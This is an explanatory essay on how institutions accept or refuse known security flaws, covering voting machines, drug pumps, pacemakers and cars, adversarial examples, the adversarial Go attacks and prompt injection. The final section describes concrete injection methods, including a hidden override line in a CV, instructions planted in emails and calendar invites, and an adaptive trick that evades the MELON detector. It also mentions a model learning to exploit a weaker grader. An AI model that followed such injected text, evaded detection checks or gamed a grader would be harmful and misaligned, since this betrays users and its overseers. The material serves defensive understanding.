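Past luck is also a poor guide because attackers have become faster. Microsoft's customers had a month to install the patch that would have stopped Code Red in 2001, and six months to install the one that would have stopped Slammer. Equifax had three days to patch its software before the first intruders arrived, though it had nine more weeks before they or others began stealing data.

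The average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023, according to Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. VulnCheck found that about 29% of the flaws first seen exploited in 2025 were attacked on or before the day their CVE entry appeared, compared with about 24% in 2024. In many of those cases, the attacks began before a patch was available. Both companies count only flaws that somebody exploited, so the figures do not mean that attackers will use a typical new flaw within a week.

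Defenders have not sped up to match. At the rate of 16% a month that Mell and Spring give, a company would close about 31% of its open flaws in 63 days but only 3% in five days. Companies install urgent patches faster, so the gap is smaller for the flaws that matter most. But to do this they need to know which flaws are urgent and which machines have them, and Equifax failed to identify the affected machines.

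In autumn 2026 authorities in three countries reported a surge in attacks that used AI. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, at least eight times the rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of the attacks are thought to have involved AI, but the figure counts all reported breaches by unauthorised access, with or without AI. Newsweek reported that on 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

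The NCSC described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, in a statement covered by CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency said they were using existing methods faster, more cheaply and more persistently, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. But cheap, persistent attacks also reach organisations that were previously too small or obscure to be worth the effort. These are the most likely to have left an old flaw open without coming to any harm.

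## 2002 to 2026: cases where security delayed, limited or reversed adoption

Unlike the four breached organisations, some institutions have refused or withdrawn a technology because it was insecure. Governments have scrapped voting machines, an American regulator has urged hospitals to stop using a drug pump, and international rules have ended sales of one car model in Europe. Most of these decisions came late, and some were more limited than is often assumed.

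### Voting without paper

Hard-to-read punch-card ballots left Florida's result in the 2000 US presidential election in dispute for weeks. Congress responded with the Help America Vote Act of 2002, which gave states money to replace punch-card and lever machines. Many counties bought direct recording electronic (DRE) machines, which store each vote in memory after the voter presses a button or touches a screen. Most of these machines kept no paper record, so officials had no separate record to recount if the software was wrong.

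Source code for a DRE voting machine made by Diebold, which supplied voting equipment to 37 states, appeared on the internet. *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System* (Kohno, Stubblefield and colleagues, 2004) found that the machine accepted voter cards that voters had programmed at home, so one person could vote many times. It also found that poll workers could alter votes or work out who had cast them.

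Maryland and Ohio hired outside specialists, who confirmed the findings. One of Maryland's teams carried out some of the attacks in a mock election. But Maryland had recently bought the voting machines, and it did not return to paper ballots until 2016.

Kohno and colleagues recommended a paper record that each voter can check and officials can recount. This system-level defence lets officials discover and correct a false count without repairing the software. It works only if voters read the record and officials count at least some of the paper, and it does not protect the secrecy of the vote.

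In 2007 California's chief elections officer, Debra Bowen, asked University of California computer scientists to examine the state's voting systems, and they found vulnerabilities in every system they tested. On 3 August Bowen withdrew approval from equipment made by Diebold, Sequoia and Hart, then immediately restored it with conditions, according to Government Technology's *California Decertifies Voting Machines, Conditions Applied for Use*. Counties could use the Diebold and Sequoia direct-recording electronic (DRE) machines only for early voting and for disabled voters on election day, with one machine per polling place, and had to count every vote from those machines by hand. Hart's DRE machine and the scanners that read paper ballots stayed in general use, with tighter security and more auditing.

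Bowen could be strict because most Californians already voted on paper. By her estimate, at least two-thirds of voters had done so at the previous general election. State law delays any withdrawal of approval by six months, and she acted just in time, six months and two days before the next statewide election.

### The Dutch and German withdrawals

The Netherlands abandoned its electronic voting machines. The government had promoted electronic voting since 1994, and local councils liked the quick results. *Electronic Voting in the Netherlands* (Jacobs and Pieters, 2009) points out that the official requirements covered power cuts and faulty components but not recounts. Ireland bought machines from the same Dutch supplier, Nedap, but in 2004 an independent commission advised against using them. Ireland never used them nationwide and eventually sold them for scrap.

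In 2006 Dutch campaigners obtained some Nedap voting machines and took them apart. On national television that October, seven weeks before a general election, they showed that anyone who replaced the program chips could make a machine miscount. They also showed that someone nearby could pick up radio signals from the display and learn how a person was voting. The government fitted chips that nobody could reprogram and put seals on the machines. But its intelligence agency found that a rival touch-screen machine gave off much stronger signals, and the minister suspended that model three weeks before the vote. The suspension affected about 10% of voters, including those in Amsterdam.

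In October 2007 the government withdrew the rules that permitted voting machines. A commission that included Jacobs had proposed replacing the machines with printers that would produce a paper ballot for the voter to check. Engineers built a prototype with enough metal shielding to block the radio signals, but it weighed almost 100 kg, and testing thousands of these printers would have been impractical. In May 2008 the government chose paper ballots, and after parliament rejected a plan to count them by machine, officials went back to counting by hand.

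German voters used Nedap voting machines in 39 districts at the 2005 federal election. In March 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled this unconstitutional because citizens could not check the count without specialist knowledge. According to the court's *Use of voting computers in 2005 Bundestag election unconstitutional* (2009), no amount of official testing could make up for that. The judges let the election result stand because they had seen no sign that any machine had malfunctioned or could have been tampered with.

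The ruling did not ban electronic voting, and the judges mentioned machines that keep a second record of each vote as a possible solution. They also rejected speed as a justification, noting that Germany could usually produce a provisional result within hours without machines. Their objection would apply even to a machine with no known flaw, so the German case is as much about the right to check a result as about security.

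### The slow return to paper in the United States

American states replaced their paperless voting machines gradually. In 2016, 22% of registered voters lived in places that used them, according to figures from the election group Verified Voting in Declare News' *What Is Meant by the Term ‘Paper Ballots’*. The share fell to 9% in 2020 and 1.3% in 2024. The Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, attributes much of this progress to federal money. Congress provided $380 million in 2018 and $425 million in 2020, after the government had designated election equipment as critical infrastructure because of cyber threats.

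By these figures, close to 99% of registered voters can now cast a vote that leaves a paper record. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *United in Security* (2026) gives 96% for 2026 and calls the other 4% paperless. It appears to count every DRE machine as paperless, although some print a record, so 96% is probably too low.

Louisiana is the last state still using paperless voting machines statewide. In 2022 its legislature required officials to audit paper ballots after each election, but according to Verified Voting they cannot do so until the state buys machines that produce them. The state expected to award a contract for the new machines at the end of 2026, more than 23 years after Kohno and colleagues first released their findings.

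Voting systems that use paper ballots still have security problems. *The real election tech vulnerabilities in 2026* (Gibson, 2026) reports that about 23% of registered voters live in places where anyone voting in person must use a touch screen that prints their ballot, and that people often fail to notice mistakes on the printout. Georgia uses such machines, and its vote-counting software has a flaw that can reveal the order in which ballots were cast. Researchers disclosed the flaw in 2022 and the supplier released a patch in 2023, but Georgia says it has made no significant software updates since 2019. In 2026 the researcher Max Springer spent about $20 on AI services to reconstruct the order of nearly all in-person ballots in the counties he studied. With one more public record, he could match individual voters to their ballots.

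There is no credible evidence that anyone has used a flaw in an American voting machine to change a result. States spent hundreds of millions of dollars to address a danger known only from researchers' demonstrations. But a paperless machine may leave no trace of a false count, so the lack of evidence is less reassuring for those machines than for the ones that replaced them.

### Drug pumps and pacemakers

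In July 2015 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised hospitals to stop using the Symbiq, a Hospira pump that delivers drugs into a patient's bloodstream. An intruder on the hospital's network could take control of the pump and change the dose. The FDA knew of no case of this happening, according to the American Hospital Association (2015).

Hospira had decided in 2013 to retire the Symbiq, a pump often cited as a device that a regulator rejected on security grounds. By the time of the FDA's warning, the company had stopped making it, and the law firm Mintz (2015) notes that it was due to leave the market completely by December. The FDA "strongly encouraged" hospitals to switch but did not order them to. It was firmer about the Symbiq than about two other Hospira models. Baker Donelson's *FDA's Cybersecurity Alert Puts Medical Device Users on Notice* (2015) points out that these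 reportedly had similar flaws, and that the FDA had warned about them in May without telling hospitals to stop using them.

In August 2017 the FDA approved a software update for about 465,000 Abbott pacemakers in the United States that an attacker within radio range could have reprogrammed. Patients had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes. Replacing a pacemaker requires surgery, and the FDA advised against removing the devices as a precaution.

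The update carried its own risk. Based on earlier updates, the manufacturer estimated that 0.003% of devices would stop working completely and 0.023% would lose their settings. If every patient had the update, about 14 pacemakers would fail and doctors would have to set up about 107 again. There were no known attacks on patients. The FDA therefore told doctors and patients to discuss whether to install the update. For a frail patient who depended on the device for every heartbeat, it could be sensible to leave the vulnerability unpatched.

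Until 2023 the FDA dealt with many such flaws only after devices were in use. A law passed in December 2022 requires companies seeking approval for a device that can connect to the internet to submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities and a list of its software components. The FDA began refusing applications without these documents in October 2023. The law requires regular patches for "known unacceptable vulnerabilities", so it allows some known vulnerabilities to remain. It does not apply to devices that were already on the market unless the manufacturer changes them enough to need a new approval.

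### Cars

In July 2015 security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network while a journalist from *Wired* was driving it on a motorway. They cut the power to the wheels from miles away, and later disabled the brakes in a car park. They had been telling the manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, about their research for almost nine months. The company had quietly released a patch a few days before his article appeared, but owners had to install it themselves or visit a dealer.

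Three days after the article, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Owners received a USB stick with the new software, and the phone network blocked the route the researchers had used. As with the pacemakers, people depended on the product and a patch existed, so the manufacturer repaired the vehicles without requiring anyone to stop driving.

UN Regulation 155, which took effect in 2021, moved the security check to before the sale. In countries that apply it, a manufacturer has to show the authorities that it manages security risks from design until after the cars are on the road, and then that each type of vehicle is adequately protected. If it can't show both, the authorities must refuse approval, and it can't sell the car. The European Union applied the rule to new types of vehicle in July 2022 and to every new car in July 2024.

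Manufacturers stopped selling some older designs that did not meet the cybersecurity rules. Porsche, for example, withdrew the petrol Macan from sale in the EU in 2024 because its electronics did not comply, but kept selling it in the United States, which does not apply the rules. Existing owners could keep driving their cars.

### Authorisation to operate

The US government also has a procedure, called authorisation to operate, for running its own systems with known flaws. Some of OPM's systems lacked this authorisation.

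When an agency wants to open a website for disability claims, its staff first judge how much harm a failure would cause, then choose protections from NIST's catalogue and install them. An assessor tests whether the protections work. The assessor must be independent of the people who built the system if its failure would do moderate or serious harm. The assessor might report 12 weaknesses, and the staff might repair nine of them before the launch.

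The staff list the other three in a plan of action and milestones, which sets out the work each repair needs, who will do it and by when. Two of the repairs are small and will take a month. The third, replacing an old database that cannot encrypt its contents, will take 18 months.

The file then goes to the authorising official, a senior manager who answers personally for the decision. The official weighs the residual risk against the value of the website and can approve the site, approve it with conditions, or refuse. The official might approve it on condition that nobody can reach the database from the internet, and set a date for a new review. If a running system fails its review, the agency is supposed to switch it off.

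This is the most formal kind of risk acceptance. The website opens with three known flaws, and if someone steals the claims data in the tenth month, investigators will find a description of the weakness signed by the official. Bowen's order in California worked much like this. It listed the voting machines' problems and set conditions for counties to keep using them.

The approval procedure works only if somebody enforces it, and nobody did at the US Office of Personnel Management. It is also slow, so in 2026 the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove approval delays that held up AI.

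### Two attempts to forbid known flaws

In July 2022 the US House of Representatives passed a defence bill with a stricter rule. Companies selling software to the Department of Homeland Security would have had to list every component in a product and certify that each was "free from all known vulnerabilities or defects affecting the security" of the product. Flashpoint, a security company, quotes the clause that limits the rule to Homeland Security contracts, though some news outlets described it as a Pentagon rule.

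Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity adviser, supported the rule because developers had long escaped liability for vulnerabilities in their products. SC Magazine reports that Dan Lorenc, who runs the software company Chainguard, called it unreasonable because no software is free of vulnerabilities. Public databases also list some bugs that are not security risks. The CVE list gained more than 300 entries a day in 2026, so a seller's accurate certificate could become false the day it was signed.

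The clause was less absolute than its critics' summaries suggested. Vumetric's *The truth about that draft law banning Uncle Sam buying insecure software* (2022) describes an exception that would have let the government buy a product with known flaws if the seller disclosed them and supplied a plan to deal with each one, similar to the plan of action in an authorisation to operate. Congress still dropped the certification and the list of components from the final act, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

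The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act became law with narrower wording. It covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, except those with their own security rules, such as cars and medical devices. Manufacturers will have to sell covered products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". A vulnerability is exploitable if an attacker could effectively use it under practical conditions. Many programs contain a free component with a flaw in a function that the program never runs. The American clause would have required the seller to declare that flaw, but under the EU act the manufacturer can argue that nobody could exploit it.

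The European rule is stricter about the flaws it covers, because it does not list a promise to repair them later as an exception. However, manufacturers apply it based on their own risk assessment, which leaves room for argument, especially over a weakness that nobody knows how to fix. After the sale, manufacturers must also handle new vulnerabilities for a support period, normally at least five years.

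The EU Cyber Resilience Act became law in December 2024, but its ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities, like most of its other requirements, does not apply until 11 December 2027. Until then, the act allows a company to sell a product with a flaw that it knows attackers could use. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the European Commission published more than 80 pages of non-binding guidance in July 2026. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a vulnerability within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using it. Freshfields' *Cyber Resilience Act reporting obligations take effect on 11 September 2026* (2026) explains that this duty extends to products already on the market. Fines for breaking the reporting rules can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

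### What made refusal possible

In nearly all of these cases, someone other than the seller could withhold approval. Bowen, the Dutch minister, the German judges and Europe's vehicle authorities all had this power, and none of them earned anything from sales. TJX and Equifax, by contrast, largely decided for themselves how much risk to take with other people's data. Having the power to stop a system was not enough, since OPM's director could have shut down its unapproved systems and did not.

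The harm was also easy to picture, though hardly any of it had happened. Campaigners rigged a voting machine on television, and a journalist lost control of a car in another demonstration. These demonstrations led to more change than some real data thefts did, perhaps because anyone can understand a stolen election or a car without brakes, while the victim of a data breach may never learn what the thief did with the data.

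The authorities' response depended mainly on whether people had an alternative. Dutch voters could go back to paper and pencil and hospitals could buy another pump, so the authorities could tell them to stop using the vulnerable devices. Jeep owners and pacemaker patients had no ready substitute, so they got a patch. California restricted DRE machines where paper was available but kept one in each polling place for voters who could not mark a ballot by hand.

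Most of the decisions came after the technology was in wide use. The main exceptions are Ireland's unused machines and the newer rules that apply before a sale. Lawmakers wrote those rules only after researchers had shown what could go wrong with earlier products. Early refusals may be more common than they appear here, because they usually go unreported. When a hospital's security team rejects a pump before purchase, there is no recall, court case or television programme to tell people outside the hospital about it.

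## 2013 to 2023: image classifiers and the first forecasts about insecure AI

Public demonstrations of security flaws helped to end electronic voting in the Netherlands and prompted a large car recall. From 2013, researchers gave equally striking demonstrations of flaws in image classifiers, which are machine-learning systems that label pictures, for example as "castle". Organisations kept adopting the classifiers, and for years few attackers exploited the flaws.

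### How to find an adversarial example

An attacker can use the same calculation to attack a network that its developers used to train it. During training, a program works out how each parameter affects the network's error, which measures how far its answer is from the correct label, and adjusts the parameters to reduce that error. The attacker instead works out how each pixel affects the error and adjusts the picture to increase it.

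Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used this idea to make networks misclassify pictures after changes that people could hardly perceive. The same change could also fool a second network that had learned from different pictures. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, published a much faster method:

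x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original picture, a list of numbers giving the brightness of each colour at each point, and x′ is the altered picture. J is the error, which depends on the network's parameters θ, the picture x and the correct label y. The gradient, ∇ₓJ, gives the rate at which the error rises with each number in x, and the sign function keeps only whether that rate is positive or negative. The attacker therefore raises a number by ε if raising it increases the error, and lowers it by ε if lowering it increases the error. No number changes by more than ε, so a small ε leaves the picture looking the same.

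Tiny changes to an image can have a large effect because there are so many of them. Suppose a very simple classifier multiplies each of 150,000 numbers, about as many as in a small colour photograph, by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. An attacker changes every number by 0.004, roughly the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. Each change moves the total by only 0.00004, but the attacker chooses them all to move it in the same direction, so together they move it by 6. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by less than 0.02, which is why a grainy photograph rarely confuses a classifier.

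Goodfellow and colleagues thought that real networks behave much like this simple adding machine, and that this explained their weakness. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found evidence against this explanation. If it were right, a network should respond in a simple, straight-line way between a picture and its altered version, but the response was more irregular in that direction than in a random one. The method reliably produces adversarial examples, but researchers have not settled why they exist.

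Later attackers changed the picture in many small steps instead of one, and after each step they cut back any change that exceeded the limit. To get a particular wrong answer, they changed the picture to reduce the classifier's error for the label they wanted. Lohn used this version in 2020 to get the photograph of Healy Hall labelled a triceratops. The classifier's top three guesses for the original photograph were castle, palace and monastery, all of them sensible. Lohn ran the attack on a free Google computing service and made many versions of it in one afternoon.

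### The record of broken defences

Goodfellow and colleagues also tried the obvious remedy of training a network on altered pictures with the correct labels. On handwritten digits, the network's error rate under attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and it also read ordinary digits slightly better. Training on random noise hardly helped. But the retrained network was still very confident when it was wrong, and the researchers had tested it only against the fast, one-step attack.

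Other researchers tried to detect altered pictures and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such methods from seven papers and evaded them all. One method, which used a second network as a detector, caught 98% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker did not know about it. Carlini and Wagner then treated the classifier and the detector as a single network and looked for changes that would fool both. They succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those used to fool the classifier alone.

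A year later Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven relied on denying the attacker a usable gradient. Such a defence might clean up each picture before classifying it, using a step with no gradient. But a cleaned picture looks much like the original, so an attacker can calculate a gradient as if the step left the picture unchanged. With methods like this, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

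The other two defences trained networks on altered pictures, as Goodfellow and colleagues had done. The better one still classified 47% of pictures correctly under attack, an improvement on defences that scored zero. But an ordinary network classifies about 95% of the same collection correctly when the pictures are unaltered.

By 2020 nearly everyone who proposed a defence tested it against attacks designed for it, which almost nobody had done in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, nevertheless got past all 13 defences they chose, using only tools other researchers already had. They found that researchers often tested a new defence with an attack that had broken an older one, without working out how to adapt it to the new one.

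Across the three studies, 30 of 32 defences failed at least in part. The researchers did not choose the defences at random, and most of the tests gave the attacker full knowledge of the network, which a criminal might lack. Even so, the failures show that an organisation had little reason to trust a defence just because it had passed its inventors' own tests.

The old methods still work. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, altered pictures using freely available image models and a technique from 2016. They tested them on leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without knowing how those models worked internally. In hundreds of attempts to make a model misidentify a person or let a prohibited image past its filter, the success rate ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. Zhang and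 colleagues call the problem "largely unsolved".

### The Go program that lost to a bad player

The board game Go offered a way to test whether classifiers were vulnerable only because they were not yet good enough. Its best programs had long been far stronger than any human. Go also seems to favour the defender, since an attacker can only make legal moves and programs learn by trying to beat an opponent.

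In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The team included researchers from FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation. They trained a rival program by having it repeatedly play a fixed copy of KataGo, with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

Their first rival tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the rival was ahead on points. The researchers fixed this with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, and the rival then lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new rival against the fixed program. It exploited a different weakness, luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring.

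The new rival won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo, running at a setting that makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 99%, and it often fell sharply only one move before the capture. The rival still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer.

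Yet the rival program plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned its strategy from records of its games, then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without anyone noticing the weakness.

KataGo's developers started including ring positions in its training in December 2022. The rival's success rate fell steeply, but after further training it won 47% of games against the improved version. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly:

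- KataGo's developers had continued the special training for another year. A new attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 version, and a different attacker won 91% at a weaker setting with a trick that did not involve rings.
- The researchers put an attacker and a defender through nine rounds of training against each other. A fresh attacker then beat the final defender in 81% of games, after less than 5% as much computation as the defender had used.
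- They built a Go program around a different type of network. It also fell for the ring trick.

The first two defences helped somewhat, and attackers won less often when the program searched further ahead. But the retrained programs kept losing to slight variations of the ring trick, which a human beginner can learn to avoid from a short explanation. Tseng and colleagues published their final version in April 2025, and no later test seems to have changed these findings.

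Wang and colleagues acknowledged that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is training by self-play, in which a program meets only an opponent that plays the way it does. Even if only such programs have this weakness, it shows that a system can be very good at its task and still be easy to fool. An organisation therefore cannot infer from a model's high average score that it will withstand an attacker.

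### Why attackers rarely bothered

Companies meanwhile put learning systems into products that people's lives depended on. In 2019 the Chinese technology company Tencent released a video of three attacks on Tesla cars. Two of them targeted learning components, according to Lohn. In one of those two, a small sticker on the road, which a driver might have mistaken for a smudge of paint, made a car that was steering itself swerve left. Tesla kept selling its driver-assistance system after the video was released.

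In 2020 Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft reported on interviews with 28 organisations about the security of their machine learning systems. Twenty-five said they did not have the right tools to protect these systems. Most had evidently adopted machine learning without waiting for a way to defend it.

Organisations could deploy image classifiers with known vulnerabilities and face few consequences, partly because attackers had easier methods. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, had full access to learning systems with millions of users and looked for ways to attack them. They concluded that the finely altered pictures in most research papers were not a significant concern for such products. Most attackers can't adjust individual pixels before a picture reaches a model, and one who can might as well substitute a completely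 different picture. Someone who wants a self-driving car to stop can project a picture of a stop sign. Evtimov and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, who found no realistic situation in which an attacker needed the changes to a picture to be invisible.

These cruder attacks were just as hard to prevent. Many of the weaknesses that Evtimov and colleagues found came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, so improving the models would not have removed them. They also found that even an attacker who knew everything about a system seldom succeeded at the first attempt, so a product could defend itself by cutting off anyone who sent it several suspicious inputs.

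In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, Bruce Schneier (2020) expected most attackers to ignore the model and break into the computer running it. Researchers had made a plastic turtle that a classifier labelled a gun from every angle. An intruder on the computer could get the same result by swapping the labels "turtle" and "gun", and could also steal the model. Schneier, who had spent much of his career on encryption, noted that spies usually get around ciphers in the same way, by breaking into the computers that use them. He wrote that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla had all faced attacks on their learning systems in the previous three years, but he did not expect such attacks to become the norm.

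This explains why there were few attacks, but it does not show that the models were safe. If an organisation fixes the more easily exploited flaws in its ordinary software, attackers have more reason to try the model. Their incentives also depend on what people use the model for. An attacker gains nothing by fooling a classifier into calling a panda a gibbon, but by 2026 people were asking commercial models whether news photographs were real and which products to buy.

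Zhang and colleagues argue that invisible changes to pictures have become useful to attackers because the user sees an ordinary picture while the model responds to something else, with nothing to warn the user. In one demonstration, a model described the drug in a picture as generally safe to take during pregnancy, although that drug can cause birth defects. Training a model to be truthful does not help, because its answer is correct for what it mistakenly recognises in the picture. However, Zhang and colleagues could not get a model with access to current news to say that a living celebrity had died, since no picture would make that a truthful answer.

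### Forecasts from 2020 and 2023

Lohn predicted in 2020 that adoption of machine learning systems would continue and that attacks on them would become common, because the attack tools were free and the weaknesses were widespread. He expected new defences to bring only short-term advantages and to keep failing against more sophisticated attackers for years.

He did not recommend a ban but asked policymakers to decide for each use whether the benefits outweighed the risks, taking account of who might attack, what they could find out about the model, and how they would get an altered input to it. A model with few inputs gives an attacker less to alter than an image classifier, in which every pixel is an input. But a model trained on the records of only a few people may reveal more about each of them. A hospital that chooses a small, simple model because it is harder to fool might therefore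 make its patients' data easier to extract.

Lohn was right about adoption and, so far, about defences. His prediction about attacks has been less accurate for altered pictures, which Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2026 had mostly remained "a theoretical curiosity". From 2022 attackers could manipulate models much more easily through prompt injection, which requires no mathematics.

In 2023 some of the researchers behind the Go attack considered whether AI would become robust before transformative AI arrived, after it arrived, or never. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. They set a low bar for robustness. A system could still make mistakes under attack, as long as nobody could practically exploit them to cause a catastrophe.

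Robustness might come before transformative AI if somebody has a sudden insight or steady progress continues for long enough. The researchers thought this unlikely if transformative AI arrived within about ten years, given how little the previous ten years of work had achieved.

If transformative AI comes before a solution, much of the economy may depend on vulnerable systems. Companies and governments would then have reason to spend far more on the problem, and AI could do part of the research. Deploying vulnerable systems would therefore help produce a solution, and general restraint could delay it. In the meantime, the weakness could affect how developers build AI, because they already use some models to train or check others. If training rewards a powerful model for getting high scores from a weaker one, the powerful model may learn to exploit the weaker model's mistakes instead of doing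 what its developers want.

The researchers cited cryptography as a field where defenders eventually gained the advantage. For centuries, codebreakers defeated one cipher after another. The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard in the 1970s, and it was broken in the 1990s, mainly because its keys were too short. Its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard, dates from 2001, and nobody had found a practical way to break it when the researchers wrote.

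The comparison with ciphers is encouraging, but it may not apply to AI systems. Each bit added to a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so cipher designers could make guessing impractical with little extra computation. Nobody has found a similar adjustment for an image classifier or a Go program.

AI might also never become robust, because the advances that help defenders tend to help attackers too. Even human-level intelligence would not make it robust, since swindlers and cults manage to manipulate people. If AI remained insecure, the researchers suggested, the owners of powerful systems might have to rely on the threat of retaliation, as nuclear states do, or on agreements not to attack each other. They thought retaliation would be a less reliable deterrent than it is with nuclear weapons, because a country can usually tell who launched a missile but often cannot tell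 who is behind a cyberattack.

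## 2022 to 2026: prompt injection, a known flaw without a fix

Suppose a recruiter uses a language model to score job applications. The software sends the model an instruction to judge whether a CV meets the requirements, followed by the CV's text. One applicant has added a hidden line telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model follows the hidden instruction, the applicant has carried out a prompt injection. The example comes from David C's NCSC article comparing the flaw with SQL injection.

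### From chatbots to web pages and email

The programmer Simon Willison gave prompt injection its name in a blog post on 12 September 2022, eleven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. At first, attackers typed instructions straight into a chatbot. In the week of Willison's post, Twitter users made a bot that promoted remote work post whatever they liked. This embarrassed the bot's owner, but the bot could do little except post.

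In early 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker could manipulate a model without prompting it directly. They hid instructions in a web page, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot followed them when a user had the page open. This is indirect prompt injection, and the CV is another example. It is more serious than direct injection because the attacker uses the model against a user who has done nothing unusual.

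Companies then connected models to mailboxes, so anyone who knew a person's address could send text to that person's assistant. In 2025 Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) describes how a crafted email could make Copilot leak confidential data without the victim clicking on anything.

Nassi, Cohen and Yair attacked Google's Gemini assistants by hiding instructions in emails and calendar invitations. When the user asked about their messages or events, the assistant read the instructions and could then switch on an appliance in the user's home or film the user through a Zoom call. After Google added protections, the researchers rated the risk as very low to medium.

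### Why there is no patch

Microsoft also fixed EchoLeak. Fixes like this close one attack route, such as a way of getting data out of the assistant, but they do not stop the model from following instructions in the material it reads.

Prompt injection is hard to fix because a language model processes instructions and data as one text. The software joins the recruiter's instruction and the applicant's CV, and the model receives them as a single series of tokens, or short pieces of text. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it to the end, and repeats this until the answer is complete. With a parameterised query, a database identifies the command before it processes the visitor's text, but a language model has no such step. David C writes that there is only ever the "next token", and concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can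 SQL injection.

Developers have tried to prevent prompt injection by training models to give priority to the developer's instructions, putting markers around outside text, or using a second program to look for attacks. David C says these methods try to impose a separation between instructions and data on a technology that does not distinguish between them. They can make an attack less likely to work, but he warns buyers about any product that claims to stop prompt injection. He is especially doubtful about blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

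He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who has less. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". An organisation that uses one therefore has to accept some residual risk, and he suggests that if it cannot, a language model may be the wrong tool.

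David C's argument is about how current models work. It leaves open whether someone could build a model that keeps instructions and data apart, and he says only that there is "a good chance" the flaw will remain. Some people at AI companies are more optimistic. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who said in July that the company's Opus 5 model was "very hard to prompt inject successfully". Both views can be true, since a very hard attack is still possible. The practical disagreement is over how hard these attacks are, which researchers can test.

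### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences. Ten dealt with prompt injection and the other two mainly with jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its developer's rules. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, some of whom had earlier broken the defences for image classifiers.

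Most of the inventors had tested their defences against a fixed list of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs not tailored to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used attacks that adapt to the defence. In one method, a program tries a set of texts, scores how close each comes to working, and has a language model rewrite the best ones for the next round. In another, the attacking model itself learns from the scores. The researchers also held an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

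| Approach | Defence tested | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Word the prompt so that the user's task stands out | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95%, compared with as little as 1% for a fixed list |
| Train the model on examples of attacks | Meta SecAlign | 96%, compared with 2% for a fixed list |
| Screen text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Over 90% |
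| Screen text with a separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Run a check that the attacker does not know about | MELON | 76% without knowledge of the defence, 95% with it |

Attackers can adapt to a defence once they know how it works. MELON, for example, checks for prompt injection by running the model a second time, with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the outside material. If the model takes the same actions in both runs, the instructions for them must have come from that material. An attacker who knew this added a line telling the model to ignore the malicious instructions if it was only writing a summary. The second run then didn't repeat the malicious actions, so the attack went undetected.

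Many successful attack texts contained nothing obviously hostile. One presented the attacker's task as a routine step that the assistant had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request, as Prompt Sandwiching does, does not help here, because the attacker's task appears to be part of that request. A detector that blocked such texts would also block a lot of ordinary office email.

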